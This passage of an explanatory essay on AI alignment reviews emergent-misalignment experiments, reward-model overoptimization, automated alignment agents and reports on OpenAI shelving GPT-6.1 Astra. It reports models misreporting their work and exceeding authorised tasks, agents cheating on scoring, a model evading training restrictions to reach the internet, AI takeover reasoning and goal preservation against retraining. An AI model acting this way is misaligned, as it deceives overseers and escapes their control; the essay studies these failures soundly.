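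A payment works only if the AI thinks it is more likely to receive the money than to succeed in taking over. Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful AI might be too confident of taking over for any promised payment to deter it. It hopes that people can first pay weaker AIs to reveal that their goals are wrong or to help align later, stronger systems. But the training that gave an AI the wrong goal might also fail to make it cautious, and people might not find out until it had a good chance of taking over.

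## What do present AI systems show about partly correct goals?

Most of these designs rely on training to give a system at least some of the intended motives. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but researchers can damage one part of a language model's behaviour, see how the rest changes, and measure how hard the damage is to repair. The chance of getting everything right depends on whether the parts succeed or fail together, as with the ten-part goal described earlier, so it matters how closely the good behaviours of real systems are linked.

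### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o by training it further on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that 20 per cent of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6 per cent of the answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish didn't count.

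In one control, the examples presented the same flawed code as material for a computer security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone was not the cause. The writer's implied intent seems to have mattered more, since it is malicious to give insecure code to someone who wants a working program, but not to a student who wants to study security flaws.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect with wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers had no such effect. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned when a grader rewarded it for wrong answers. A reward is a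 number and contains no examples of how a villain talks, so the model had probably learned how villains talk before this training.

### Features behind the effect

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. They picked out ten features, from 2.1 million, that strongly affected misalignment. The one with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

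One possible explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on. Training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, because this makes the training answers more likely. Those characters also do other bad things, so the model's behaviour gets worse elsewhere too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with evidence from four models that anyone can download. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

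Good behaviour seems to have its own features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found features that had weakened in the misaligned models, and strengthening some of them made the models behave well.

Further training also reversed the effect quickly. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Retraining it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to the original fault, left 0.5 per cent misaligned. But some other kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps, and the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

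### A warning and a reason for hope

People who worry about small errors can take these experiments as a warning. The researchers trained a model only to write bad code, and it began to recommend crimes. If developers of a superintelligence made a similar mistake in one part of its training, the fault might spread to parts they had got right.

The same links could also help developers. If good behaviours come together, training a few of them may produce others, including some that nobody thought to train. Training on health advice repaired the damage from training on insecure code, which is evidence for this. Training that works this way is closer to a process that gets all ten parts of a goal right or none than to ten independent attempts.

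Both readings can be correct, because strong links between behaviours make total success and total failure more likely than a mixture. But the links in these experiments mostly concern the difference between a helpful assistant and a villain. Many errors that matter for the fragility of value are subtler. A model trained on ancient Greek texts might learn to imitate an otherwise decent person who owned slaves, and strengthening that character wouldn't remove its acceptance of slavery.

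The links are also weaker than the most striking examples suggest. After training on 6,000 pieces of bad code, GPT-4o still gave acceptable or incoherent answers 94 per cent of the time on the larger set of questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. Wang and colleagues found that the kind of misbehaviour varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

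The training data also contained many bad examples. In mixtures of good and bad examples, Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 75 per cent of the code was insecure, or when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong. A few mistakes in a careful dataset would make up a much smaller proportion, though these results don't establish that smaller proportions are safe.

### Problems with the evidence

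Nadaf tested the idea of a shared persona on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller model from Alibaba. Before any harmful training, he compared the model's internal activity when instructions described the speaker as reckless with its activity when they described the same speaker as careful. The difference between the two was similar in four unrelated fields. Blocking this shared pattern during harmful training cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to the original model raised the share to as much as 45.4 per cent.

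This is strong evidence that the pattern matters in that model. But blocking it stopped the model from learning the narrow task as well as the unwanted behaviour. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the original contrast in the model's answers. His models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8 per cent for those trained on the educational version.

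The ease of repair is also in dispute. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained the same Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to repair the model and protect it from the second round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid repair disappeared, and they could make the repaired model misaligned again. They studied only one model, so this doesn't refute the results for GPT-4o. Similar checks on other models would show how much of the quick repair is real.

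They also found little change in how their models responded to openly harmful requests. The damage appeared mainly in harmful answers to harmless questions. At least in those models, refusing to help criminals and giving honest advice were partly separate behaviours.

### Pushing too hard on a proxy

Other experiments train models on an imperfect score instead of bad examples. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train a language model to score highly on it. By Goodhart's law, raising the score may eventually stop improving the answers.

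In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

They measured optimisation pressure by the KL divergence, or how far the probabilities of a model's answers have moved from where they started. At first, the gold score rose with the square root of this distance, so moving four times as far only doubled the gain. One way to apply pressure is to generate N answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The distance is then log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.4 for ten answers and 3.6 for a hundred. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but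 their gold scores peaked at about the same distance.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested how the peak depends on the amount of data used to train the proxy. Their gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and their Qwen3 proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers. In their mathematical model, the average gain can't exceed

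σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted distance, M is the number of comparisons, σ is how much answers vary in quality, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever is smaller, K or the term for the data, sets the limit. More pressure therefore stops helping when there is too little data to support it.

The peak gain in the experiments grew very slowly, roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40 per cent, and doubling it from its level at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, growth in line with log M fitted about as well.

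Goldilocks' Law, described earlier, guarantees only that some safe level of optimisation exists. Aouad and colleagues give developers a rough idea of how the best level changes with the amount of data. But their mathematical model assumes that answer quality follows a bell curve, and in their experiments they only chose among answers an ordinary model had already written. Like a quantilizer, this procedure can't produce an action the original system would never take. They leave tests with human judges, and tests that train the language model itself, for future work.

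Gold scores also rise and then fall when models train on written criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was tested on medical questions unlike those in its training. Its gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240, then fell while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this curve. A judge who gives every answer five marks too many still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-rated one does no harm. The curve appears only if the proxy especially overrates the answers that optimisation tends to find. In these experiments, researchers could tell when this happened because they had a gold score to check against. For a superintelligence, they would need some other measure of what people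 value, which might itself be a proxy.

### AI systems that repair other AI systems

Developers can also try to correct bad behaviour after they find it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an AI agent that reduced several faults in language models with little human help. In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten faults to work on, including deception, power-seeking, revealing private information, and sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

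For each fault, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, such as Qwen3.5-2B or Llama-3.2-3B. Each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes on one processor, and the whole search to 48 hours. The agents could not use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

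A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Its overall score was the geometric mean of its scores on three to five tests. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scored zero overall, just as the earlier value function √(xy) is zero when either x or y is zero.

For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced nearly all the faults in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for ideas from human researchers. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the 28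 researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

These results support the view that people can repair known faults without damaging everything else. They give less support to the idea that improving one kind of good behaviour also improves the others, because when agents trained a model to do well on only one test, the improvement didn't reliably carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues also note that fixing one fault can worsen another, so in their most ambitious trial they had an agent address all ten faults together.

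In that trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent for good behaviour in the simulated conversations. The released Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The winning method used only about 2,400 examples, though the early version had already received some alignment training. The trial resembles the plan for each generation of AI to help align a slightly stronger one, but it covered only one such step and ten faults.

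The agents also cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model, hoping for a lucky score. Chen and colleagues excluded those attempts, but they warn that more determined cheating might be harder to catch. They didn't test whether the repairs would last through extensive further training on other tasks. People had already identified the ten faults and built tests for them, so the study provides much more evidence about repairing faults than about discovering them.

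### A newer model that behaved worse

A month later, OpenAI found that a newer model could be worse aligned than the one before it. On 28 September 2026, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

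According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved in another respect, as it was less likely to stop before finishing a task, a fault that OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted limits. OpenAI planned to investigate what caused the other faults, so it is too early to conclude that training for persistence produced them.

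OpenAI noticed the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra and kept the model from the public, which supports the view that errors can be corrected. The case also counts against assuming that each generation will be better aligned than the last. The size of the setback is unclear. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse in two safety evaluations, which the original newspaper report didn't identify.

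### Alignment "on easy mode"

Some researchers find the record so far reassuring. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn from it. He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If one does, learning from past mistakes may not help on the first critical try.

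Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger also thinks the crucial problem will be overseeing systems more intelligent than people. Present models can be badly misaligned but still easy to retrain, because developers control their weights, their training and the computers they run on. Repairing GPT-4o in 35 steps doesn't test the theory of goal preservation, which predicts resistance from a system that has a settled goal, understands that retraining would change it, and can act to prevent that.

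Present AI systems that evade some of their restrictions are still far less powerful than the theory assumes. On 20 September 2026, a different OpenAI model evaded restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot on the internet. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A superintelligence might do irreversible harm in that time, but OpenAI was still able to stop this model.

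Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a system's whole goal. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, a "toxic persona" feature inside the models became more active, but the models still showed no misalignment on the main test. Looking inside a model can therefore reveal warning signs that don't appear in its answers. But the researchers already knew which feature to look for, and they don't know whether the same approach would uncover faults nobody has seen before.

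Passing many tests doesn't rule out rare failures. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests, its failure rate in similar situations could still plausibly be as high as one in a thousand, or about 1,000 failures in a million decisions. The tests are even weaker evidence about how it would behave in situations unlike any of them.

Present language models may not have a complete value function for tests to reveal. Their behaviour can change greatly when researchers strengthen one internal feature, so they may lack a single stable ranking of outcomes. Even if a model has one, tests for deception and sycophancy cover only a small part of it. A model could pass them all and still leave friendship out of its plans for an island, or give safety 100 times too much weight.
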